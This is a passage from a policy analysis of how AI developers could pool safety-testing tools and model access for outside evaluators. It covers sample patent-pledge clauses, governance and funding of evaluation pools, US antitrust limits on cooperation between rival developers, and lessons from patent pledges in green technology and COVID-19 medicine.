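A developer could write a pledge that fits this case better than either instrument. The clauses below are illustrative, and no company has adopted them. They grant a public licence because people can rely on a licence more safely than on a statement of intent.

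The field of use should cover safety tools wherever they run, without opening the rest of the owner's portfolio:

> The owner grants everyone a free, worldwide licence under its patents to make, use, sell and share tools that mainly test, monitor or filter AI systems. The licence covers such a tool inside a commercial product, but not the rest of the product.

The word "mainly" will cause arguments, as similar wording may in SAIL. A developer can use a safety classifier to score a model's answers during training, which may make the model more useful as well as safer. If the owner excluded training, a developer could use the tool to find a fault in a model but not to correct it. The owner might reasonably allow training that reduces the behaviour the tool detects, and accept that rivals will gain something from it.

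Users also need to know that the permission will outlast a change of management:

> The owner may exclude future patents from this pledge by public notice, but may not withdraw the licence from any patent it applied for before the notice.

This lets the owner stop contributing without taking rights away from anyone who has already built a tool. SAIL goes further by also covering later patents that trace back to a licensed one. A safety pledge should do the same, or the owner could use a follow-up patent to block a tool it had permitted.

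A sale needs its own clause, since it could otherwise undo the promise:

> Every later owner takes the patent subject to this licence. The owner will sell a patent, or license it exclusively, only to someone who accepts these terms in writing.

The written acceptance gives users another defence if a court decides that a public licence doesn't automatically bind the buyer. A public list of the patents would make it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance.

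The owner will want some protection against people who use its patents while suing over their own:

> If a user sues anyone for patent infringement over a tool in this field, the owner may end that user's licence 30 days after written notice, unless the user drops the suit. This does not apply to a suit brought in response to an earlier patent suit. The owner may not end the licence because a user competes with it, criticises it, reports a fault, brings another kind of claim or challenges a patent's validity.

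SAIL suspends members who challenge a licensed patent, which makes sense among companies that want to avoid patent disputes. It would be a poor rule for a safety pledge, because researchers are well placed to show that a patented testing method was already common knowledge. Defining the "user" is harder. If the term covers a whole university, a research group could lose its classifier because the university's licensing office sued a software company over a monitoring patent. Limiting it to the group, however, would let a large company sue through one subsidiary and keep using the pledge through another. The clause could treat companies under common control as one user and count each university research group separately, though the owner would then have to tolerate some suits from universities that benefit from its pledge.

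## Rules for running a pool, and the limits set by competition law

A company can write a patent pledge alone, but a pool needs people to decide on applications from new organisations, respond when developers run short of computing power, and deal with users who break the rules. The contributors can do this themselves, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum do, or appoint an independent organisation. A government can also do it, as the US National Science Foundation does for the NAIRR pilot. Any pool has to settle who makes at least eight decisions, and the table shows what might follow from each choice.

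| Decision | Contributors decide | An independent body decides | A government decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | They can keep out rivals and critics | It can apply published criteria to everyone | It may exclude foreigners |
| What counts as a contribution | They may overvalue whatever they have to spare | It can count testers' work, but has to estimate its value | It can require contributions by law |
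| Who gets scarce access | They know their capacity, but may favour harmless projects | It can choose on merit, but only within what developers supply | It may put national security first |
| Who can suspend a user | They can act within minutes, even against a critic | It acts more slowly and needs to see the logs | It may act on secret evidence |
| Who hears appeals | The company judges its own case | People with no stake can decide | Courts decide, usually slowly |
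| Who pays | They do, and can stop after a bad report | It has to raise money, often from the contributors | Taxpayers do, if the budget survives |
| What the pool reports | They may leave out their own refusals | It can name developers that refuse or delay | It may classify the results |
| What happens when a contributor leaves | They can excuse one another from the rules | It can enforce exit terms that are in the contract | It can forbid a company to leave |

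### Entry, access and appeals

Contributors who write the entry rules tend to admit organisations like themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's members all build leading models, and outsiders can only advise them. The Forum invited comments on its jailbreak framework until 21 December 2026, and said it would review them in consultation with its members. That is normal for a trade body, but in a pool of model access the same arrangement would let developers write the rules for the people who test their models.

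An independent body could apply published criteria, though these can also exclude people. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors should have a track record in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and strong internal security. The university group has no track record and can't build one without access. A pool could let newcomers test released models first and give them deeper access after one competent study.

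Unlike a voluntary pool, a government can compel a developer that stays out. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and would create a regulator to enforce this, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It has not yet published a draft law or said which companies the law would cover. Government control also exposes a pool to politics. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the US government's shutdown of Fable 5 in mid-2026 showed that it could switch off a leading model overnight. After that, a developer might hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a government body.

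Deciding what counts as a contribution is hard because dollar values are misleading. Suppose a developer gives credits with a list price of $1 million, but answering the requests costs it only $300,000. A university gives 500 hours of expert time, worth $75,000, to write secret questions. At list price, the developer has given 13 times as much as the university, but its gift cost only four times as much and may include no deeper access to its models. A pool can avoid arguments over the relative value of different contributions by setting a fixed minimum for each type of member. For example, a developer might have to provide one named model with its filters off, and a research group might have to provide 200 new questions a year.

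Decisions about scarce access are best split between the developer and a committee with no developers on it. The developer should set the number of testers in advance, say four groups a quarter with 20,000 attempts each, because only it knows how many its staff and machines can support. The committee could then choose the groups. If the developer chose them, it could turn away an unwelcome group by claiming to be full. The developer could still object to a choice on a short list of grounds, such as the tester also working for a competitor.

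If a developer suspends a user in an emergency, a panel of three people, none of them from that developer, could review the decision within ten working days. The review needs to be quick because much of the useful testing happens shortly before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers share models for outside review up to 30 days before release, and a three-week appeal would use up most of that time. The panel should also decide whether a suspension by one developer affects the user's access to the other four, since an automatic ban would let one engineer's mistake stop the whole study.

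Public reports should cover how long access took as well as how many applicants got it. Two developers might each approve 18 of 20 groups, but if one takes three weeks and the other five months, the second developer's testers may start work after the model is released to the public. A pool could publish each developer's typical waiting time and its numbers of refusals and suspensions without revealing anything about the models.

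The rule for a departing contributor should depend on what it contributed. Patent permissions can continue without the contributor's help, as they do under SAIL. Model access requires the developer's continued help, so a developer should have to give six months' notice and let current tests finish. Everyone who has seen secret questions must keep them secret after leaving. An administrator can also leave, as happened with the AI Safety Fund.

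### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is a small pool of money for research that has raised a little over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes some of the work it has funded, including the Virology Capabilities Test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The test addresses whether leading models could enable malicious people to do dangerous work with viruses.

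The Meridian Institute, rather than the companies, administered the fund at first. The institute is separate from Meridian Labs, which works on Inspect. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed the institute's independence. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the Forum announced more grants, chosen from more than 100 proposals, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

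The fund's largest corporate backers now belong to the trade body that distributes its money, so a researcher whose project might embarrass one of them has reason to wonder whether the reviewers are impartial. This doesn't prove that anyone has steered grants away from awkward subjects. The fund lost its independent administrator because a nonprofit closed, which gave the companies more control without anyone having to argue for it. A pool could guard against this by naming a reserve administrator from the start. It could also let board members with no ties to the contributors choose any replacement.

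### Paying evaluators without making them dependent

Koivula and Tlaie want a much larger pool that pays for assessments of models. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The smallest contribution would roughly equal the total the AI Safety Fund has raised. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money and that an independent nonprofit run the fund, citing Meridian's original role as a precedent.

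The fund, not the developers, would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that some AI assessors hold shares in a developer they used to work for, and some may hope to work for one later. The fund would therefore set rules on independence, move assessors to a different company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

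Pooling would weaken each developer's influence over its assessor. An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from one developer could collapse if that developer didn't renew its contract. If five developers pay equally into a fund, one that dislikes a report can withdraw only a fifth of the money, and the others will notice. A levy on total spending on computing power would be fairer than one on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending. The contributors also share an interest in lenient assessments and could together let the fund shrink, though commitments of several years would make that harder.

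Even with a fund, evaluators would still depend on developers for access, as METR does even though it takes no payment. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that numerous safety groups agreed in private but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. He named none of them and was attacking the company at the time, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. But it does suggest that a fund should come with access rules that no single developer can change.

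The White House Accord's signatories agreed to have third-party auditors check their internal controls and to have an independent committee of the board review the audits, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company could apparently meet that commitment by choosing and paying its own auditor, which is the arrangement Koivula and Tlaie want to end. The board committee gives some protection, but its members still owe their duties to the company.

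### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that could take over several of these decisions. The plan grew out of Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body that would test leading models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States.

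Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers at the industry's expense. FINRA has strong powers because US law requires most brokers to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog for AI that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

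The three companies went ahead anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on such a body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the body would operate without government oversight and might launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of late November, it had apparently not launched.

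*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could make it easier to pool model access, because an evaluator could prove once that its security was good enough instead of satisfying five developers separately. But the companies haven't said what the authority could do to a member that ignored its standards. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a developer that failed a test could leave the authority and release its model anyway.

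People disagree about how much such a body can achieve. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulation can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Both can be right about a pool, because a private body could do the narrow job of checking an evaluator's security well, but forcing a reluctant developer to admit the evaluator probably requires a law.

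Developers that publish their models' weights have a particular reason to worry, because the three founders sell their leading models as closed services and may write standards that suit that business. If a rule required developers to repair a jailbreak within 14 days, a company that runs its model on its own servers could manage it, but a company that had published the weights could repair only its own copy and not those other people had downloaded. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover open and closed models from every country, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems, and proposed including open-source representatives on the board.

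Including open models makes sense for safety because nobody can recall them after release, but companies that sell access to their models also have a commercial reason to burden free competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition. His warning was about regulation in general, but it also applies to private standards. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, so he is unlikely to accept a standard that treats publication itself as a fault. The authority could reduce the conflict by stating what a model must not do and letting each developer decide how to prevent it.

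### Why agreements between rivals attract scrutiny

A pool of rival developers must also comply with competition law. A company that raises its prices or stops improving its product normally loses customers to its rivals. If all the leading companies agree to do this, customers have nowhere better to go. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, therefore forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

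A court first asks whether there was an agreement. A developer that delays a model by its own choice hasn't broken section 1, even if others later do the same. If there was an agreement of a kind such as price fixing, the court treats it as illegal in itself ("per se"), without considering its claimed benefits. The court judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms.

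The choice of legal test often decides the case. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare restriction on output. The US Supreme Court took a strict view even under the rule of reason in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe.

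Five developers that share a test can still compete on everything else, and the test may help each of them make a better product. But if they agree to delay their products, they stop competing on speed. The table below lists arrangements that limit competition to different degrees. Its last column is a rough guide, since a court would look at the details.

| What the five developers agree | What each still decides alone | Legal risk |
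|---|---|---|
| To share a secret test through a neutral host | Release dates, prices and features | Low |
| To publish their results in the same format | The same, including whether to release a model that fails | Low |
| To tell one another their release dates so that testing can start on time | Release dates, but knowing what rivals plan | Moderate |
| Not to release a model until it passes | Prices and features | Disputed |
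| To stop training for six months | Prices, and little about the pace of development | High |
| Not to make models safer than the common standard | Everything except safety | High |

An independent administrator can remove the problem in the third row. Each developer could give its release date to the administrator, which would schedule the testers without telling anyone else, including the other developers. Koivula and Tlaie likewise argue that an independent nonprofit would ease competition concerns about their assessment fund.

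Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes experts who disagree about the fourth and fifth rows. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers harmed their case by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, meaning restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work.

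Lawrence's argument is stronger for a short delay tied to a specific test than for a general slowdown. If the five developers promise not to release a model while a shared test is running, the delay lasts a few weeks and protects the test. A six-month halt to all their training is harder to tie to a joint project. The developers might answer that the project is avoiding an accident that would destroy the market, but a court would have to predict that accident to weigh it.

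A safety agreement can also break the law by doing too little, as the last row shows. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that AI developers could face similar charges if they jointly agreed not to adopt safety measures. A pool's standards should therefore set a minimum and leave members free to exceed it.

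### Legal routes and the argument over a waiver

Felstead proposes several ways to reassure developers. Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which already ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. The act also limits damages to the actual loss, whereas someone who wins a US antitrust case normally receives three times the loss. Developers that cost their customers $10 million would owe that amount instead of $30 million. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, but Felstead would permit some that reduce a demonstrable risk, under a public process with a time limit and a way to review the decision.

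Congress could also copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a Business Review, in which it gives its view of a specific plan.

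These routes differ in how well they protect developers from private lawsuits.

| Route | Needs Congress? | Joint testing | Agreed pause | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA as it stands | No | Probably covered | Excluded | Yes, for actual losses if the developers have notified the authorities |
| NCRPA with Felstead's change | Yes | Probably covered | Covered if tied to a specific danger | Yes, on the same terms |
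| Exemption for sharing safety information | Yes | Covers the exchange of findings | Probably not covered | Not over the exempt sharing |
| New agency guidelines | No | Could be covered | Depends on the agencies | Yes |
| Business Review | No | Covered if the department approves | Covered if the department approves | Yes |

Private lawsuits are a real possibility. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers rely partly on the other leaders' public support for Amodei's essay and on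 a statement that senior employees signed in July, according to Huamani (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers may struggle to show that a few public endorsements amounted to an agreement. Their complaint is also about a collective slowdown, which developers in a pool can avoid while still sharing tests and admitting outside evaluators. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for rules.

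Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the work of giving people confidence in AI could begin without an exemption. This conflicts with Amodei's request less than it seems to, because Amodei wanted the waiver for joint limits. Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Holland & Knight observes that this step requires no coordination between rivals.

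Altman's view is more convincing for most of what a safety pool does. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Forum members exchange warnings, apparently without any exemption. But the fear of enforcement still slows cooperation, since the Forum's agreement took about a year to prepare. A small evaluator or university doesn't have the resources for that. Clear guidelines would help such organisations more than they would help Google.

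A developer can also use competition law as an excuse for not showing anyone an unfinished model. Asking for a Business Review of a specific testing plan would be good evidence that its concern about the law is genuine. The response might be unfavorable. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

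### Sharing warnings about copied models

The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are cooperating through the Forum against attempts to copy their models. A copier typically opens many accounts, sends huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy may gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards, which is a safety problem, and may sell for less, which is a commercial problem for the three companies. Warning each other about copying attempts helps with both problems, so the companies' motives don't settle whether the cooperation is legal.

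What they agree to do with a warning matters more. Suppose Google tells the other two that 3,000 new accounts have sent nearly identical questions from the same network. Each company checks its own accounts and decides for itself whether to block anyone. This looks much like the exchange of cyber threat information that Congress has protected. But if all three agreed to refuse service to a named start-up, they would jointly deny a possible competitor something it may need. The start-up could call that a boycott, and the companies would have to explain why separate decisions weren't enough. An agreement to ban all customers from building competing models would be even harder to defend as a safety measure.

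The university group could be mistaken for someone copying the models, because it sends 25,000 similar tasks, 5,000 to each of five models, and records every answer. If one developer reported the group's accounts as suspicious, the others might close the group's accounts with them within a day. Competition law would probably offer the group little help if each company had decided independently.

A pool that shares both warnings and model access therefore needs rules for how the two interact. Developers could check a list of approved testers before reporting an account, and a warning could describe the suspicious behaviour without recommending a response. The administrator should also tell a reported testing group what it is accused of, because the test plan in the group's application may be enough to clear it.

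## Why pledges outside AI often left access unchanged

Approval from competition authorities would let developers pool safety tools and model access, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone used them. Patent pledges in other industries have had this problem. Some covered hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of patents without a clear effect on access, while a few better-organised schemes achieved more.

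### When permission is the only thing missing

The argument against relying on a pledge has three premises:

1. A promise not to enforce a patent removes, at most, a legal barrier. It removes nothing if the owner has no patent in the user's country or would never have sued.
2. To use an invention, people must also know about it, obtain the know-how that the patent leaves out, afford the equipment and staff, and trust that the permission will last.
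3. Somebody who lacks any of these things won't use the invention, even with permission.

A pledge therefore creates new users only among people who already have everything except permission, and there may be very few of them. Suppose 200 factories could benefit from a patented method of cleaning wastewater. One in ten has heard of it, 40 per cent of those can get the know-how, and half of those can afford the equipment, which leaves four. If the patent deters two of the four, and one of those two trusts the pledge enough to invest, the pledge adds one user:

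200 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

If the owner also advertised the method and sent engineers to help, half the factories might hear of it and 80 per cent of those might get it working, so the same pledge would add ten users.

Permission is sometimes the main obstacle. In March 2020, Labrador Diagnostics used patents from the failed blood-testing company Theranos to sue the French company bioMérieux and a subsidiary while they were developing COVID-19 tests. After bad publicity, Labrador's parent company ended the lawsuit and offered free licences for COVID-19 testing, as Contreras (2024) recounts in *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19*. The test makers already had the scientists and the money, so removing the patent threat helped them a lot.

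The barriers also affect one another. News of a pledge can make an invention better known, and Contreras suggests that a pledge may signal that the owner is willing to share know-how, perhaps for payment. A pledge protects even people who have never heard of it, such as an engineer who independently invents the same method. But she would probably have used the method anyway, so the pledge protects her without increasing the number of users.

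### The Eco-Patent Commons

IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched the Eco-Patent Commons in January 2008 to spread environmentally friendly technology. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents covering 94 inventions. They irrevocably promised not to enforce these patents against products and processes that helped the environment, unless the user brought certain patent claims against them. Users paid nothing and didn't have to register.

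*Green Technology Diffusion* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018) examined whether the pledged inventions spread. It counted how often later patents cited them, since a citation can show that an inventor built on earlier work. It compared 90 pledged inventions with 94 controls from outside the commons, matched by patent office, year and type of technology, using citations up to 2016.

The researchers compared how citations changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the pledged patents received 30 citations a year before the pledge and 24 afterwards, while the controls went from 40 to 32. Both fell by 20 per cent, so the pledge would seem to have had no effect. Without the controls, someone might have blamed the pledge for a decline caused by the patents' age.

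The actual results resembled this example. The pledged patents attracted about 25 per cent fewer citations than the controls, and the gap didn't change after the pledge. That estimate accounts for citations normally rising for a few years and then declining. Simpler models put the gap at between a third and almost a half, with weak evidence that it widened after the pledge. The main model's margin of error on the change is plus or minus about 16 per cent of the controls' citation rate, so the study rules out a large increase in citations but not a small one.

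Contreras and colleagues also sent questions to 71 inventors whose patents cited a pledged patent. Only ten answered, all from companies that belonged to the commons. Half knew about the citation, but none knew that the cited patent was in the commons. The sample is tiny, but if the members' own inventors hadn't noticed the pledge, outsiders probably hadn't either.

Several company representatives had expected the main users to be in developing countries. But the companies held none of these patents in low-income countries, so anyone there could already use the inventions legally. People there were more likely to need training and technical help, which the commons didn't offer.

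The choice of patents was another weakness. For *Pledging Patents for the Public Good* (2019), Contreras, Hall and Helmers interviewed representatives of seven member companies, most of which had set out to pledge only patents that weren't central to their business. One chose a patent because a senior environmental manager was among its inventors. By July 2017, the owners had stopped paying renewal fees on 29 of the 90 original patents in the study, and another 30 had reached the end of their terms. This didn't hurt users, because anyone may use an invention once its patent lapses, but the unpaid fees suggest that the owners thought many of the patents weren't worth keeping.

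The commons charged no membership fee, and several representatives said their employers probably wouldn't have joined if it had. Without fees, though, it had no budget. Two organisations ran it in turn, apparently as a favour to IBM, and neither received extra money for the work. The website listed patents by company instead of by technology, gave some wrong patent numbers, and didn't explain what each invention was good for.

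The organisers chose not to make users register because they thought registration would put people off. As a result, the companies couldn't tell whether anyone was using their patents, and they had no success stories to show senior managers or the press. Nobody contributed a patent after 2011. DuPont and Hitachi left in 2013, when the second organisation took over. The commons closed in 2016, and no member resisted. At least three of the seven representatives didn't know it had closed when the researchers interviewed them more than a year later.

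Citations can miss much of the use of pledged patents. If a factory used a pledged method to clean its wastewater, the use would appear in the data only if somebody patented an improvement that cited the original. The exceptions in the pledge may also have discouraged companies from patenting improvements, since a company that enforced its patents against a member could lose the pledge's protection. Citations can also overstate use, because applicants may cite an invention they have never tried, and patent examiners add many citations. Contreras and colleagues got similar results when they counted only applicants' own citations.

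The study is therefore good evidence that the commons didn't lead to much new patented technology, but weaker evidence about everyday use. The interviews partly fill this gap, since a company that knew of a successful user would have had strong reason to publicise it. Neither kind of evidence shows what would have happened if the companies had pledged their best patents and sent engineers to help people use them.

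### Half a million patents against COVID-19

The Open COVID Pledge, launched in April 2020, was much larger. Intel joined first, and Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft followed within two weeks. By mid-June more than 30 organisations had pledged an estimated 500,000 patents. Contreras, who helped to organise the pledge, says the designers wanted a legally enforceable commitment that would also bind anyone who later bought the patents. It was a public licence, so users didn't have to negotiate or identify the patents they needed. The standard licence covered only work against COVID-19 and was due to end by January 2023, because the designers thought large companies would reject anything broader.

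The number of patents pledged is a poor measure of how useful the pledge was. Large technology companies pledged thousands or tens of thousands each, and IBM pledged all of its patents. Some covered ways to detect viruses or design drugs, but others, such as those for choosing a safe driving route or measuring how much people trust an online message, would have been less useful to a hospital. Contreras rates the quantity of pledged rights as high for digital technology, medium for protective equipment and low for vaccines and treatments.

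Contreras gives examples of useful work connected with the pledge but doesn't say how many users it had. Researchers linked to Harvard Medical School released their vaccine designs under the pledge. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published files for four 3D-printable respirators. A British project designed a cheap, portable ventilator. These are examples of participants sharing their own work, and they don't show whether outsiders used the patents that Intel or IBM had pledged.

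Contreras acknowledges that the pledge's effects are hard to measure, but he is optimistic that it encouraged innovators by opening whole fields, such as contact-tracing software. This is plausible, particularly for small companies that couldn't afford to search thousands of patents. However, he has a personal stake in the project's success, and it is unclear how many of the companies that made the pledge would have sued anyone over COVID-19 work without it. The pledge may have done some good that nobody recorded, but the size of the pledge isn't evidence of that.

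In March 2020, Medtronic released the design files and software for one of its ventilators, along with permission to make and sell it. The files gave manufacturers a much better start than a patent alone would have. Medtronic also asked users to register, so unlike the Eco-Patent Commons, it could at least count the people who downloaded the files.

Users also had reasons to doubt that pandemic promises would last. Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech less than two years after making the vaccine pledge that the UK High Court later analysed, arguing that the pledge no longer bound it. Oxford University announced that it expected products based on its COVID-19 inventions to be cheap, but reportedly gave AstraZeneca an exclusive licence for its vaccine with no limit on prices. Defenders of that deal point out that low-income countries received many doses at modest cost. An exclusive licence may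 sometimes improve access more than an open offer that nobody takes up, provided the licensed company can make the product.

### The vaccine makers that stayed out

Vaccine makers contributed little to the Open COVID Pledge and were just as reluctant to join the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), which the World Health Organization (WHO) started in May 2020 with Costa Rica and other partners. C-TAP sought know-how and data as well as patents, so it was designed to address a barrier that the Eco-Patent Commons had not addressed.

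*Make pooling work to end pandemics* (Hochberger, 2022), a report for the Dutch health organisation Wemos, found that no private pharmaceutical company had shared its technology through the WHO's COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) by late 2022. The pool had secured only two licences, from public research organisations in Spain and the United States. Hochberger interviewed 21 people, including WHO staff, funders, campaigners and drug industry representatives, and all of them agreed that the pool had too little money, staff and political support.

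A few companies contributed to C-TAP later. Medigen, a Taiwanese manufacturer, licensed its vaccine in August 2023 (Anderson, 2023, *WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence from Private Pharmaceutical Company*), and SD Biosensor licensed its rapid-test technology that December. C-TAP finished with six licences covering 15 technologies (MyJoyOnline, *WHO introduces Health Technology Access Pool*). But Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna never joined, citing the cost and risk of developing vaccines.

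SD Biosensor's contribution shows what know-how can add. EATG's *WHO and Medicines Patent Pool announce sublicensing agreement for rapid diagnostic test* reports that the Nigerian company Codix Bio later obtained the right to use the technology and help manufacturing the tests. The company planned to start with HIV tests. The technology was still useful after the emergency, but it reached its first manufacturer too late for the worst of the pandemic.

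More staff might have brought C-TAP more licences from universities and smaller companies, but it is less clear that they would have persuaded Pfizer, which stood to earn a great deal by keeping exclusive rights to its vaccine. Hochberger found that governments could influence public research institutes but had been less successful with private companies. She recommends that governments attach conditions to research funding early, before a product exists and its owner has a strong bargaining position. They could also buy the rights, or offer tax relief and faster approval to companies that share.

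These remedies would have done little for the Eco-Patent Commons, which already had plenty of patents but needed a better catalogue, technical help and people to look for users. C-TAP was prepared to transfer know-how but never received the most important vaccines. The Open COVID Pledge had some of both problems, because its largest contributions were in digital technology, where nobody counted the users, and its smallest were in vaccines. In all three schemes, companies seem to have been more willing to share rights they valued less.

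### The Medicines Patent Pool

Drug companies have been more willing to contribute valuable patents to the Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid created in 2010. The pool's sublicences let generic manufacturers sell the drugs in certain developing countries. Patent owners can keep their exclusive rights in richer countries, where they earn most of their money, and some also receive royalties from the sublicences.

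Medicines Patent Pool's *Update on Progress of MPP Sublicensees* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the pool had agreements with 22 patent holders, covering products including 13 HIV medicines and three oral COVID-19 treatments. Some companies were therefore willing to license COVID-19 products, although the leading vaccine makers avoided C-TAP. One likely reason is that C-TAP sought worldwide licences, which would have let new competitors into the owners' most profitable markets.

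The best evidence on the pool's effects comes from *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), which found a large and immediate increase in licensing when a patent entered the pool. An earlier version of the study, described in *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on drug licensing, compared drugs in the pool with drugs whose owners had started negotiating but failed to reach an agreement. For a given drug and country, the chance that at least one generic manufacturer had a licence rose more than fivefold.

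Market entry and sales also increased, but much less than licensing. Galasso and Schankerman attribute the difference to how the pool bundles countries into a single licence. If a licence covers 100 countries but the manufacturer wants to sell in only ten, the number of countries with a licensed manufacturer may rise by 100, while patients in 90 of them get no new product. Counting licences therefore exaggerates the pool's effect on patients, just as counting patents exaggerates the effect of a pledge.

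Companies that refused to join may have owned drugs with different commercial prospects, which could bias the comparison. Galasso and Schankerman's 2021 working paper of the same title reports that the results held under methods designed to account for such differences. The effects were smaller in countries where HIV was common, possibly because governments there were already making their own deals with drug companies.

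*Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019) studies the same pool using licensing contracts, public purchases, clinical trials and drug approvals. Wang describes a 7 per cent increase in the share of generic drugs in her article for The Conversation, *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*. The gain is modest whether it means 7 per cent of the previous share or seven percentage points. She also found that the pool didn't reduce companies' incentives to innovate.

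The pool's effect on prices is harder to isolate. The pool licenses several manufacturers to make the same product so that they compete, but donors were also paying for HIV drugs, and some buyers were combining their orders to get better terms. *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* lists these efforts alongside the pool. HIV treatment had reached 18.2 million people by 2016, but not all of that was due to the pool. The donors' money gave generic manufacturers a reason to use their licences, because they could expect to sell the drugs.

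The pool also has staff to do work that the Eco-Patent Commons left to its visitors. In an agreement with the WHO, it offers to help identify the most important products, analyse patents, find manufacturers and choose who receives sublicences (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025). According to the pool's *From innovation to access*, its public database covers more than 32,000 patent applications for 208 health products, so a manufacturer can check a product's patent status in each country. Passing on know-how still takes time, even with dedicated staff. Only three of the 13 partners in the pool's programme to spread mRNA vaccine technology had completed the transfer and produced their first batches.

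### Two patent networks with similar aims

The LOT Network, which Google started in 2014, succeeded at the simpler task of protecting members from companies that buy patents in order to sue. Members promise not to let their patents pass to such companies. The network had attracted 180 members and more than 180,000 patents by late 2017. The Defensive Patent License, which also launched in 2014 and had similar goals, attracted few members.

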